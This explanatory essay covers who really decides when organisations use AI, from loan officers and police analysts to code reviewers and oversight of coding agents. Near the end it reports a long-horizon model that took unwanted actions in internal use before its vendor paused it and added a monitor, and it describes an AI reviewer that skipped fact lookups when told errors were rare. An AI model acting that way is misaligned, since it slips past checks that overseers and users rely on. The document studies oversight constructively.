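Staff rarely test like this, because they avoid tasks on which the system has failed. Gans shows how this avoidance can continue after the system improves. Suppose a legal department stops using a system for German contracts after some bad mistakes in March, and the vendor fixes the problem in June. Nobody in the department tries a German contract again, so they never see the results that would change their minds and don't benefit from the improvement. Gans assumes that updates never make a system worse at anything. Real updates can, so the department has good reason to be cautious, but also another reason to test again.

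Gans accepts that deliberate testing may be too dangerous where mistakes have serious consequences, but the department can avoid that danger by testing the system without acting on its answers. It could keep twenty German contracts that its lawyers have already reviewed and run them through the system after every update. It could also try tasks slightly different from those it already trusts the system with. In Gans's model, a good result on one task makes users more confident about similar ones, so they can gradually extend their use of the system. The department could learn something about other German contracts from a good result on German leases, but very little about Japanese ones.

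## Who makes the decision once a model is in use

Testing a model helps only if the results reach whoever decides how far to follow it, and that may not be the person officially responsible. Suppose a bank's rules let a loan officer refuse any application, which gives her formal authority. If she approves whatever the model approves because she has forty more files to get through, the model's output determines the decision, and she has lost real authority even though the rules haven't changed.

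How often a person agrees with a model does not by itself show who has real authority. A loan officer who agrees with the model on 980 of 1,000 loans may have checked every file and found the model nearly always right, or she may have checked none. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a framework for designing work with AI, suggests looking at whether the organisation lets front-line staff act on a recommendation by themselves, whether the output goes to them or to a supervisor, and what happens when a person and the AI disagree.

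### Why a firm might let a person overrule a good AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a firm should let an employee or an AI decide when it also wants the employee to gather information. The AI's choices match the firm's interests better, but an employee who expects the AI to decide has less reason to gather information. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares this danger to falling asleep at the wheel.

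As a simplified example, suppose a firm needs a supplier. An AI identifies the best one for the firm, worth 1, with probability r. A buyer identifies his own favourite, worth 0.9 to the firm, with probability e, which depends on his effort. The buyer gets only 60% as much satisfaction from the AI's choice as from his favourite. If neither finds a supplier, the firm and the buyer both get nothing.

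If the AI decides, the buyer's research matters only when the AI has found nothing. If the buyer decides, his research also lets him replace the AI's choice with one he prefers. Assume that the cost of effort rises with its square, and that without an AI he would find his favourite 90% of the time. He then chooses

effort if the AI decides: e = 0.9 × (1 − r)

effort if the buyer decides: e = 0.9 × (1 − 0.6r)

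and the firm can expect

value if the AI decides = r + (1 − r) × e × 0.9

value if the buyer decides = e × 0.9 + (1 − e) × r

| How often the AI finds the best supplier (r) | Buyer's effort if the AI decides | Buyer's effort if he decides | Value to the firm if the AI decides | Value to the firm if the buyer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
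| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A better AI leads the buyer to put in less effort, especially if the AI decides. An AI that succeeds half the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, because the research the buyer stops doing is worth more than what the AI finds. The firm should let the buyer decide until the AI succeeds about 87% of the time, even though he will sometimes pick a slightly worse supplier.

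Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm that needs its employees' effort may be better off investing less in its AI's reliability or adopting a biased AI. In the example, a buyer who got only 30% as much satisfaction from the AI's choices would do more research to avoid them. At r = 0.8, this would raise the firm's expected value from 0.85 to 0.87, as long as the AI's choices were still the best for the firm.

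That advice would be hard to defend in a hospital, where patients would suffer from the less reliable tool. The example also rules out paying buyers for this work, which a firm could do if it can see how much research they do. Still, the central prediction is plausible, and recruiters in a later experiment did make less effort when they had a better AI. An organisation that upgrades its model may therefore find that its staff contribute less.

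### The people who read the map for the police

In the supplier example, either the buyer or the AI decides. Real authority can also pass to someone between the model and its users, as happened in the Dutch police.

The police have used a program called the Criminal Anticipation System since 2013. It divides a city into blocks of 125 by 125 metres and the day into four-hour periods. It then estimates the chance of crime in each block and period from 50 variables, such as recent incidents, family income and the distance to the nearest known burglar. Commanders were supposed to use the maps it produced to decide where and when to send officers. *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018) describes what happened in one large city, based on 410 hours of observation and 18 interviews.

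The data scientist who built the program doubted that police officers would interpret its maps themselves, so the police gave this task to back-office staff who had looked up information for managers and detectives, and renamed them "intelligence officers". They were only meant to add some context. But the maps regularly showed whole districts covered in hotspots, and some predicted car burglaries in places where cars were not allowed, so the intelligence officers had to choose what to pass on.

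They sometimes chose hotspots for reasons other than the risk of crime. On one occasion the map showed two familiar hotspots and two that had never appeared before. An intelligence officer and her colleague picked the new ones because they thought officers would get bored of seeing the same places.

The selection went on a single slide, sometimes with the name of a suspect the intelligence officer had found in another database. At one briefing, some police officers objected that the man on the slide was a much tougher criminal and that watching him for causing a nuisance was ridiculous. The commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link.

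After a year, commanders had to meet an intelligence officer every morning before the briefing. Intelligence officers also became the main source for the weekly lists of police tasks, which neighbourhood officers had previously drawn up. The commanders still gave the orders. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, a later paper on 31 months of the same research, describes how the intelligence officers first passed on predictions, then interpreted them, and finally replaced them with their own judgements.

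Suppose the city covers 50 square kilometres, or 3,200 blocks, and the map marks 100 of them. If the slide shows two, the program has ruled out 3,100 blocks and a person has chosen 2 from the remaining 100. Police officers saw only the finished slide, and they increasingly believed that the data were more objective than their colleagues. One said that a neighbourhood officer has his own agenda, and the data might point to something completely different.

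The program used logistic regression, a fairly simple method that combines the variables with fixed weights, so its developer could in principle have listed them. Even so, the intelligence officers complained that they could not tell which variables mattered most. Much of the opacity seems to have come from how the police organised the work.

Waardenburg and colleagues did not measure crime, so we don't know whether the intelligence officers improved on the program's predictions or made them worse. The police would also find it hard to tell, because when a patrol finds nothing at a hotspot, either the program or the person who chose the hotspot may have been wrong. If a police force stored every map with the hotspots that staff chose and their reasons, it could at least compare those hotspots with the ones they left out.

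It would also need to decide who is responsible for the selection. Fest and colleagues found that data professionals in the same police force had discretion and were aware of public values, but often played down their own responsibility. The sociologists Brayne and Christin found something similar in police and courts. They argue that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold anyone to account.

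### The bank whose consultants cannot say no

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) describes a large banking group that removed its loan consultants' right to decide. The researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the AI system, which they call CleverLoan.

Consultants could change or ignore the recommendations of an earlier tool, but since 2017 CleverLoan has approved or refused loans of up to $100,000 and set their terms. A consultant enters the customer's details, receives a decision within minutes and explains it to the customer using a guide that the system generates. If the system refuses the loan, she has to turn the customer down, even if she has known him for years and he offers to pay a higher interest rate.

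The bank did this because consultants had judged customers inconsistently, many loans had gone unpaid, and applications that took weeks were driving customers to online banks. According to Strich and colleagues, defaults fell and profits rose after the bank introduced CleverLoan, though they don't give figures or a comparison that would separate its effect from other changes.

Much of the consultant's real authority had passed to the system's supplier, though customers might think it had passed to a machine. Only a few of the supplier's staff knew how the system reached its decisions, and they told nobody at the bank, not even its managers. When the system linked recent arrival in Germany to a higher risk of default, the supplier's management board had to approve the use of length of stay as a criterion. The bank was still the lender, and it bore the losses if its consultants entered false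 data.

Some consultants entered false data. Experienced consultants worked out that the system refused people who had not lived in Germany for long, and that it did not check the dates. One explained that changing one year to two could turn a refusal into an approval. The consultants had lost the formal right to decide but regained some real authority, because the system depended on what they typed.

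This could also damage the system's later decisions, since it learns from repayments. Suppose 1,000 customers have lived in Germany for two years, and 5% of them default. If consultants pass off 100 newcomers as two-year residents, and 20% of those default, the bank's records show 70 defaults among 1,100 customers, or 6.4%. The system would then overestimate the risk of the genuine two-year residents. The supplier used software to detect suspicious changes. The supplier usually did nothing about a single consultant but responded to a cluster in one branch.

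Employees whom the bank had moved from the front desk into consulting liked the system much more. They could now do a job they had not previously been qualified for, and they could point to the screen when a customer objected to a refusal. One said this was much nicer because she did not have to get involved in the discussion. But the customer was then arguing with someone who could not change the decision and could not always explain it. In a comparative field study, Mayer (2025) found that clients were more willing to accept an AI's decision when experts learned what those clients needed and adapted their explanations. Experts who did not do this lost authority with their clients.

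Whether the bank was right to remove its consultants' discretion depends on what they knew. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of a company that lends to small businesses, found that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when loans depended on "soft" information, such as an impression of the owner's character. They added less when their interests diverged from the company's or when they had too much to take in. A consumer car loan probably involves little soft information, so it suits an automatic decision better than a loan to a new restaurant. The bank intended to extend automated processes to commercial loans, where it could lose more by ignoring its consultants.

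### Tools that courts and newsrooms leave unused

An organisation can also install a model without giving it real authority. Christin, a sociologist, observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and later studied three criminal courts in the United States and one in France. The Stanford News article *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) reports that managers in both fields liked to describe their organisations as modern and data-driven, while many of their staff did their best to ignore the data.

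Editorial managers had software installed on every employee's computer that showed how many people were reading each article and for how long. Writers in some newsrooms did not use it, and a few avoided it on principle. One writer found the numbers stressful and tried not to look. Many judges and prosecutors likewise did not use the risk scores they received. A former prosecutor preferred to look at what a defendant had done, because the score was only as good as its inputs, which were controversial.

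*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found the same thing in Pennsylvania, where criminal court judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020. The study attributes this more to organisational factors than to the judges' attitude to algorithms. After years of public resistance, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool so much that it gave judges little information, which did not always reach them. Counties also differed in whether judges usually asked for the background report that the tool was linked to.

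An unused tool is therefore not always a case of algorithm aversion. Most bail judges in another study would have done better to follow an algorithm, but a judge loses nothing by ignoring a tool that gives her no useful information. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) lists other pressures on criminal courts. Staff have many cases and few resources, must by law both protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions, and work under public scrutiny. A judge might cite a score only when it supports a decision she has to defend.

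A tool kept mainly for show can mislead outsiders. If a county reports that it uses a risk score and its jail population then falls by 5%, people elsewhere may credit the score and buy the tool. To find out whether the score had any effect, the county would have to compare decisions made with and without it, not just count the judges who received it.

### Targets for following the model: the UnitedHealth dispute

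Managers can judge staff on how closely they follow a model, which gives the model real authority without changing who has the formal right to decide. The best-known allegation that a company did this concerns UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, and a tool called nH Predict. The tool estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

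In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota on behalf of customers of its Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance scheme for older Americans. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and stop paying for care too early, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions. That month, Ross and Herman reported in the health publication STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

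If such a target applied to an employee's patients as a group, it would leave her little room for judgement. Suppose she has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each. The total is 850 days, so a 1% margin is 8.5 days. If one patient needed ten more days because of an infection, that alone would exceed the margin, and to meet the target she would have to discharge some of the other 49 earlier than predicted.

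UnitedHealth denies the allegations and says the lawsuit has no merit. It says it uses the tool as a guide to inform families and care providers about what help a patient may need, not to make coverage decisions. It says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The families also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, because patients who appeal win about nine times out of ten. This figure calls for caution because, according to the complaint itself, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, but some who should have appealed were probably too ill to do so.

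In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law takes precedence over them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company had told customers in its plan documents that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, and the court could examine whether it had kept to that. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true, and the case moved on to the exchange of evidence.

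The contract claims therefore depend on whether doctors had real authority or only formal authority. A doctor's signature on each refusal would show who had the right to decide. Records of targets, dismissals and departures from the predictions would be much better evidence of whether the doctor's judgement could change the decision. The federal agency that runs Medicare has told insurers that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end a patient's care on the basis of that prediction alone. An insurer could follow this rule on paper by having a doctor review every file, and still defeat its purpose by setting a target that discourages the doctor from departing from the prediction.

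### How blame changes the weight people give a model

Even without a target, an employee may follow a model against her own judgement because she expects less trouble if she does. Albright found that lenient bail recommendations made judges more lenient in marginal cases, and argues that the recommendations protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, a judge can say that she followed the official advice.

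The effect is easy to see in a small calculation. Suppose a judge minds jailing somebody who would have behaved well at a cost of 1, and releasing somebody who commits a crime at a cost of 4, much of which is public criticism. If p is the chance of a crime, she releases the defendant when

4p < 1 − p

that is, when p is below 20%. If a recommendation to release halves the criticism-laden cost from 4 to 2, she releases defendants up to a risk of 33%. If she would have to defend herself for ignoring a recommendation to detain, and the cost rises to 8, she releases only those below 11%. Her estimate of p is the same in all three cases. The recommendation has changed her decision without changing her mind about the defendant.

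This makes it harder to measure how much weight people give to a model's advice. A company that sees its staff move towards the model's answers may conclude that they have come to trust it, when they have only learned that nobody gets into trouble for agreeing with it. Better information about the model's accuracy would help people who misjudge it, but would do little for people who are protecting themselves from blame.

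Doctors face a similar problem with the courts. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose, and whose patient had then come to harm. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, they judged a doctor who rejected the advice no more favourably than one who accepted it.

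Radiologists face more legal risk when they disagree with an AI that turns out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 73% when an AI had detected the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too.

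In both studies, members of the public read short descriptions, whereas a real jury would hear experts from both sides. But a radiologist's behaviour depends on what she expects a jury to do. If she thinks an ignored flag will look terrible in court, she may order a scan for every flag, even those she is confident are false. The flags would then greatly affect patients' care even in a department that considered the tool poor. A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording the tool's rate of false alarms and agreeing in advance when a radiologist may dismiss a flag, so that she has more than her own word to defend her decision.

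### What European law requires of the person in charge

The European Union's AI Act is meant to ensure that somebody can overrule a high-risk AI system. The uses the Act classes as high-risk include judging whether a person is creditworthy, selecting job applicants and pricing life and health insurance.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it is behaving oddly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anybody acts on it.

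Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

The word "authority" matters most for a bank like the one that uses CleverLoan. Its consultants can't change a decision, so they can't oversee it. But the Act doesn't require the overseer to meet the customer, so the bank could appoint a small credit team with the power to reverse refusals. Consultants would then need a way to send doubtful cases to that team, or it would rarely help the customers who need it.

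The Act is less clear about an employee who is allowed to overrule a system but whose bonus depends on agreeing with it. She has formal authority, and Article 26 does not mention targets, but a regulator could reasonably argue that the organisation has not given her the support she needs.

SCHUFA, the German credit agency that also supplies data to CleverLoan, argued before the EU's highest court that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the court held that, under data protection law, producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if the lender has the formal authority to decide. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee pass on the result.

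An amending law that came into force in July 2026 gave organisations more time to prepare for the Act's duties. The duties for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). A bank that starts using a system before December 2027 still has to follow data protection law.

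### Whether oversight rules protect people or shift the blame

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that rules of this kind work. He examined 41 such policies and compared the oversight they require with research on what people can do. He concludes that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. The policies may even do harm, because they make it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that somebody will be watching it.

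Requiring a person to approve a model's decisions can put the blame in the wrong place. Suppose a welfare agency buys a model that marks 5% of honest claims as fraudulent, and gives a clerk three minutes to review each flagged claim. When a family wrongly loses its income, the agency can point out that the clerk approved the decision and had the power to reverse it. The people who chose the model and set the time limit had far more influence over the error, but the file does not name them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in the clerk's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

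Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before putting it into use. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the decision. These requirements would make it much harder to treat a clerk's signature as a safeguard. They would also delay some useful systems, and a small agency may lack the money or staff to produce the evidence.

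Oversight rules are easier to justify when the person overseeing the model has a task she can do. The child-protection screeners could look up a family's correct history, so their right to overrule a wrong score was useful. Someone who has lost a benefit also needs to reach an official who can reopen the case, even if that official would not have caught the error in advance. Case workers at the Danish Business Authority can raise a threshold or withdraw a bad model, so their control extends beyond single cases.

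Rules can also strengthen employees' position within the organisation. A clerk who complains that three minutes is too short is harder to dismiss if she can point to a legal duty to give her training, authority and support. Green's objection still applies if the regulator checks only whether the organisation has named an overseer. It is much weaker if the regulator also asks how much time the overseer has, how often she has reversed a decision, and what happened to her when she did.

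## Whether human review keeps pace with AI output

Reviewing a document or code written by a model takes longer than reviewing a score. A clerk reviewing a flagged benefit claim can compare one result with the family's records. A lawyer reviewing a 30-page contract drafted by a model has to check definitions, figures and references, each of which could be wrong in a different way. For code, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reading every changed part, working out what it should do, running the tests and comparing the result with the task takes far more effort than clicking "approve".

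Agents make review harder still, because they may act before anyone checks their work. If an agent pays a customer the wrong refund, a reviewer who catches the mistake afterwards can only try to get the money back. An organisation therefore has to decide how much of the output people will check, how carefully, and which actions must wait for their approval.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

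People may pay less attention to a system they believe is good, as the theory of effort and authority predicts. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to decide whether each applicant was good enough at maths for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers.

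In one experiment, recruiters randomly received either no AI tool or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always. Those with a tool were told how accurate it was. Recruiters judged four applications alone and eight with the tool, with feedback after each. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback.

| Tool | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
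|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Practically perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool clearly spent longer on each application than those with the 85% tool. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The group with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but that difference is on the border of statistical significance.

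Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results from people working with AI if the AI is of lower quality. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the tool that was 85% accurate would have beaten both groups of recruiters by about ten points on its own. A recruiter who accepted its every recommendation would have scored 85%. Recruiters with that tool rejected about 26% of its recommendations, and the override formula implies that the tool was right in roughly 70% of those cases. They spent little time on the applications but still overruled the tool too often. For a task like this one, the firm would do better to let the good tool decide than to buy a worse one.

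Collins also notes that the descriptions the recruiters read said one tool had performed "very well" and the other only "well", so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the percentages did. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result on time.

### Whether better systems get less checking

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked drafts for wrong figures and could look up the facts behind them, with nine lookups covering every line. When the instructions gave an error rate of 3% but 30% of drafts contained an error, the model made about seven fewer lookups per draft. Errors then got through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none otherwise. The model corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, so all the missed errors came from lookups it didn't make.

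The model made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched between the two at a stated error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. People probably change more gradually, but a firm that uses an AI reviewer should be careful what it tells the reviewer about the quality of the drafts.

For human reviewers, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. It also cites work by Bastani and Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as an AI becomes more accurate. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose checking a document properly takes effort that a reviewer values at €2, and her only reward for it is a bonus for each error she finds. She needs a bonus of at least

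€2 / share of documents with an error

A reviewer motivated only by money would need a reward of €20 per error found if 10% of documents contain an error, €200 if 1% do and €2,000 if 0.1% do. Most reviewers also care about doing their job well, so a firm wouldn't have to pay that much, but it can't expect the same attention for the same reward as errors become rarer.

A more accurate system can leave an organisation with more errors if it produces more work. Suppose a firm goes from producing 1,000 documents a month, 4% of them faulty, to producing 3,000, 2% of them faulty. It now has 60 faulty documents a month instead of 40, and its reviewers have three times as many documents to search to find them.

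### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before the developer merges it into the product.

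By April 2026, developers who had been active for at least three months were writing an average of 44.3 changes a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in monthly changes.

AI's contribution to the increase is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI use raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave much smaller average effects, one of which was not statistically significant.

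The company's total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. Applying the study's percentages to an initial 100 changes gives a rough picture of what happened to human review:

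| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The number of changes with a written comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled as the company produced far more changes. A reviewer may read a short change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment, and the study cannot distinguish these approvals from ones given without thought.

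Reviews with comments also took longer. Before the increase, 90% of changes that received such a review were finished within about 63 hours, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by letting more changes skip human review, which its official measure of merged changes did not show.

This company had many new code repositories and no limit on AI tool spending, so He and colleagues regard its gains as an upper bound for the industry. But review is under pressure elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while human review comments per line of code fell. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes people made with AI closed without explicit review.

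### What a flat reversal rate can show

Developers at the software company continued to merge most changes, though the share fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. If AI had introduced many faults that quickly broke the product, developers would probably have reversed more changes, so the decline is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

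The researchers also checked whether bug fixes followed AI-written changes. In the week after such a change was merged, the developer who submitted it was more likely to submit a bug fix, but also more likely to submit a new feature, by almost the same margin. These developers seem to have been busier in general, rather than specifically doing more repairs.

A reversal rate can still hide a decline in quality, because developers reverse only the faults that somebody notices:

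reversal rate = share of changes with a fault × share of faults that someone notices and reverses

If 4% of changes have a fault and developers notice and reverse half of those, the reversal rate is 2%. If 8% have a fault and developers reverse a quarter of those, the rate is still 2%, although the product receives twice as many faults per change. The second case is a concern at a company where people read less of the code. The doctor who never ordered biopsies for patients only the machine flagged had the same problem, because her records could not include cancers that nobody looked for.

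The rate also leaves out code that works today but will be hard to modify next year, and security weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. The company could learn more by asking experienced developers to closely read 100 unreviewed changes chosen at random.

### Approving each step or stepping in

A person who oversees an agent can approve each action before it happens, or let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people do this with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions. For users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts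 working until it stops.)

Experienced users give AI agents more freedom and interrupt them somewhat more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to monitoring the agent and stepping in. The Decoder emphasises how small the increase in interruptions is. Both readings fit the numbers. The data don't show whether interruptions came in time to prevent harm. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in about a third of the time to supply missing context or correct the agent, and 17% of the time because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

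Anthropic sells the product and used its own model to classify these reasons. The company can't see whether users check the finished work afterwards. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

When people have to approve each step, they stop reading what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a week and its user spends five seconds approving each, she spends 83 minutes on approvals and probably understands very little of what she approved. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public platform are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked her only about irreversible actions would ask eight times, and she could spend ten minutes on each decision in about the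 same total time. This works only if the software can tell which actions are irreversible.

For the other actions, she has to notice problems while the agent works or when it finishes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps at length, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with the new display and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

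*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants were confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a specific fault.

### Review in law and public services

When a law firm says a person has reviewed a brief, it may mean very different things. Suppose a model drafts a brief that cites 40 cases. Confirming that a case exists might take a minute, or 40 minutes for all of them. Reading a case to see whether it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or ten hours for all of them. A partner who signs the brief after only the quicker check has caught invented cases but not real ones that the model misdescribed.

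AI can also help people check legal documents. A court may issue a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but someone still has to check that the papers meet the requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people with an AI assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate than people without one. This may be partly because the reviewers have a list of specific requirements and so know what evidence to look for, unlike a lawyer who reviews a model's advice on strategy.

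In public services, a good reviewer can still miss errors if the organisation sends her the wrong selection of outputs. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, although it did not test how well reviewers perform. Suppose a council's model sorts 10,000 letters and sends a clerk the 500 with the lowest confidence scores. If the model sorted 100 of the other 9,500 wrongly, she will never see those errors, however careful she is. The council should also send her a random sample of those 9,500 letters.

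The choice of cases also affects how much work reviewers have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer comparing only accuracy would have missed this difference in staff costs.

### Checking a random sample

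An organisation that can't check every output carefully can do so for a random sample. Suppose an insurer's model writes 100,000 letters to customers each month. Staff who glanced at every letter for ten seconds would need about 278 hours and would miss most errors. They could instead spend 20 minutes on each of 299 randomly chosen letters, which would take about 100 hours.

If none of the 299 letters contains an error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. If 1% of letters were wrong, the chance of drawing 299 correct ones would be

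0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%

In general, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the insurer needs about 3/p letters without an error:

| Error rate to rule out | Letters needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Staff have to choose the letters at random, since a team that picks its own examples will probably pick good ones. If the insurer wants to allow for one error in the sample, it has to plan for 473 letters from the start. If the vendor updates the model or customers begin to ask about something new, the result no longer applies and the insurer has to draw a new sample.

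The checking also has to be reliable. If reviewers find only 70% of errors, a clean sample of 299 shows only that the error rate is below about 1.4% (1% divided by 0.7). The insurer can estimate the share of errors that reviewers find by hiding faulty letters among the ones they check. If it hides 50 and they find 35, the estimate is roughly 70%.

Even a reliable check of 299 letters provides very little evidence about rare, severe errors. Suppose one letter in 10,000 wrongly tells a customer that she has flood insurance. The model sends ten such letters a month, but the sample has a 3% chance of including any of them. If each letter eventually costs €200,000, each month's ten letters will cost €2 million. Another 900 letters with minor errors that cost €10 each would add only €9,000. The insurer's error rate would be 0.91%, below the 1% that the audit is meant to rule out, but the ten flood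 insurance letters would account for nearly all of its losses.

The insurer should therefore look for severe errors where they are most likely, much as the Swedish clinics gave the highest-scoring scans a second reader. If all ten bad letters are among the 2,000 that mention flooding, a random sample of 600 of those has a more than 95% chance of including at least one. This requires somebody to think of flooding in advance. For dangers nobody has thought of, the insurer has to rely on complaints, staff reports and limits on what the model may promise.

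Bodkin and colleagues would audit people's understanding as well as the output. Under their proposal for AI companies, independent auditors would select a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If those people couldn't explain it, they would have to stop developing it until they could. The audit would show whether anyone would know how to repair the work if it failed, which a sample of correct outputs can't show. US bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that wanted to audit either the output of these systems or its staff's understanding of it would have to design its own audit.

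### Withdrawing an agent and restoring it

An organisation also needs a way to reduce its trust in an agent that is already in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model had taken unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not captured.

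OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it until the user has looked at what happened. When the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor and restored limited access.

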